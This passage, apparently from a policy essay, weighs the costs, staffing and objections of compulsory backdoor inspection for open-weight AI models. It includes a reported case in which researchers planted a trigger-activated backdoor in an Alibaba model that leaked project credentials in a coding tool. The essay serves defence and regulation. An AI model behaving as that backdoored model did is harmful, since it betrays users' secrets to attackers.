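Lawmakers also have to decide how much a clean inspection should protect the company that paid for it. Under SB 813, if somebody sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but thinks courts may count an audit in the company's favour. Complete protection would be worse because it would encourage companies to buy the easiest audit available.

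### What it would cost

Suppose the non-profit took the most popular 0.1% of the 3,273,389 repositories in Düzgün's scan and tested each one once a year for $5,000. That would cost

3,273 × $5,000 ≈ $16.4 million a year

The total depends heavily on the price of a test and on how often models change.

| What the non-profit tests | At $500 per test | At $5,000 | At $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 200 models, once a year | $0.1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
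| Top 0.1%, once a year | $1.6 million | $16.4 million | $164 million |
| Top 0.1%, three times a year | $4.9 million | $49 million | $491 million |

There seems to be no published price for a thorough backdoor test of an open-weight model, so $5,000 is a guess. As a rough check, Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million, which is £660,000 for each of 100 technical staff, or £3,000 each per day over about 220 working days. At $1.35 to the pound, that is roughly $4,000 a day. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but it includes computing, management and all the institute's other expenses.

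At that rate, $5,000 buys little more than one day of an expert's time. This might be enough to run automatic scanners and read the results, but it wouldn't pay for a long manual search. Spending $50,000 would buy about 12 days and still be cheap compared with many Common Criteria evaluations.

Finding the staff could be harder than finding the money. If each model takes 1.25 days to test, testing the top 0.1% of models once a year would take about 19 people. At 12.5 days each, it would take about 186. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised organisations that evaluate the safety of leading AI systems, and most of them are busy with other work.

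The budget also needs to cover disputes and quality checks. Having a public laboratory repeat 5% of the tests at $5,000 each would add about $0.8 million. False alarms could cost more. If Microsoft's trigger scanner had a false-alarm rate of 20%, about the highest plausible rate given its small test, it would wrongly flag about 650 of the 3,273 models. A second $5,000 test on each of those would add over $3 million.

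The industry could afford $16.4 million, which is about 0.13% of what Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face and less than a fifth of the British institute's yearly budget. Whether the tests are worth the money is less certain. If a test that catches every attack is worth just under $15 to each business that uses the model, a $5,000 test pays for itself at about 340 business users, and a $50,000 test at about 3,400. Download counts can't show which models have enough business users. The $15 is also based on a rate measured for malicious code, so the figure for backdoors could be much lower or higher.

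A sensible start would be to test the top 200 models thoroughly. Even at $50,000 each, this would cost $10 million and cover about half of all downloads. The non-profit could then use the results to decide whether to test the next 3,000.

### Objections to compulsory inspection

Compulsory inspection might drive away the volunteers who make most public models, especially if each had to hire an inspector or write a compliance report. Under the levy, though, an inspector can download a model and test it without asking its maker for anything, and 99.9% of models would get only automatic scans. The few volunteers with very popular models would still have to answer questions or contest a bad result. Some would find that annoying enough to stop, so the regime should let them ignore the inspector and accept a label saying their model's origins are unconfirmed.

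Inspectors could also end up deciding what models may output. To prevent this, the grounds for withdrawing a model should be narrow, such as harmful code, a hidden trigger that others can reproduce, or a false claim about who made it. Many people would also like hubs to remove models without safety filters, and the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike told Stokel-Walker that such models were "certainly problematic". But when a model is openly advertised as unfiltered, the person who downloads it isn't being deceived. Governments that want to ban models on other grounds can use ordinary laws rather than the inspectors.

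Accreditation can create another kind of gatekeeper. A few large organisations dominate product testing, partly because they can spread the cost of equipment and accreditation across many kinds of product. If only accredited companies could report a malicious model, the regime would exclude people like Düzgün, who have found many of the known attacks. Anyone should be able to submit a finding, as long as an accredited inspector can reproduce it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

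No inspection regime can completely remove the danger of false assurance. Many investors think a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Model users could likewise assume that a model that passes inspection has no backdoors. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in an Alibaba model. When the model ran in a coding tool and its input contained the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. The researchers think almost none of the tools companies run today would have detected the attack.

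Few people will read a list of tests and error rates, so the label on an inspected model shouldn't include the word "safe" or a green tick. Either could leave users worse off than no inspection if it led them to drop other precautions, such as limiting what the model can do. For example, a retailer whose model issues refunds should still require a human to approve large ones, whatever the inspector found.

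Attackers may move to hubs that don't take part, and a copy of one of Düzgün's five models stayed in Ollama's library after Hugging Face had removed the original. But KIberblick identified that copy without downloading it, so a hub could check for known files with almost no effort. The regime also wouldn't need every hub to cooperate. If popular loading software warned users about models without an inspection result, they would still see the warning if an attacker moved to another hub. People who switched the warning off would be as unprotected as they are now.

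Companies worry that each state or country will set its own rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because it feared they would add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this by letting a company reuse an audit obtained under similar rules elsewhere, after checking for gaps. Countries could likewise accept each other's model inspections, as they do with Common Criteria certificates.

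Rivalry between governments is a bigger obstacle. China restricts the transfer of some data abroad, and the United States restricts deals that would give certain countries access to AI technology and data. Brundage and colleagues expect such rules to make cross-border audits difficult, and suggest letting several governments appoint members of the oversight board. Even so, developers in China and the United States may not trust an inspector from the other country.

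Laboratories in rival countries can check each other's findings more easily when a model's weights are open. If an American laboratory finds a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, it can publish the trigger, and a Chinese laboratory can download the same model and try the trigger, so neither has to trust the other. A clean result is harder to trust, because a laboratory might hide a backdoor that its own government found useful. A bank in Frankfurt could reasonably ask for clean results from laboratories in two rival countries before running the model.
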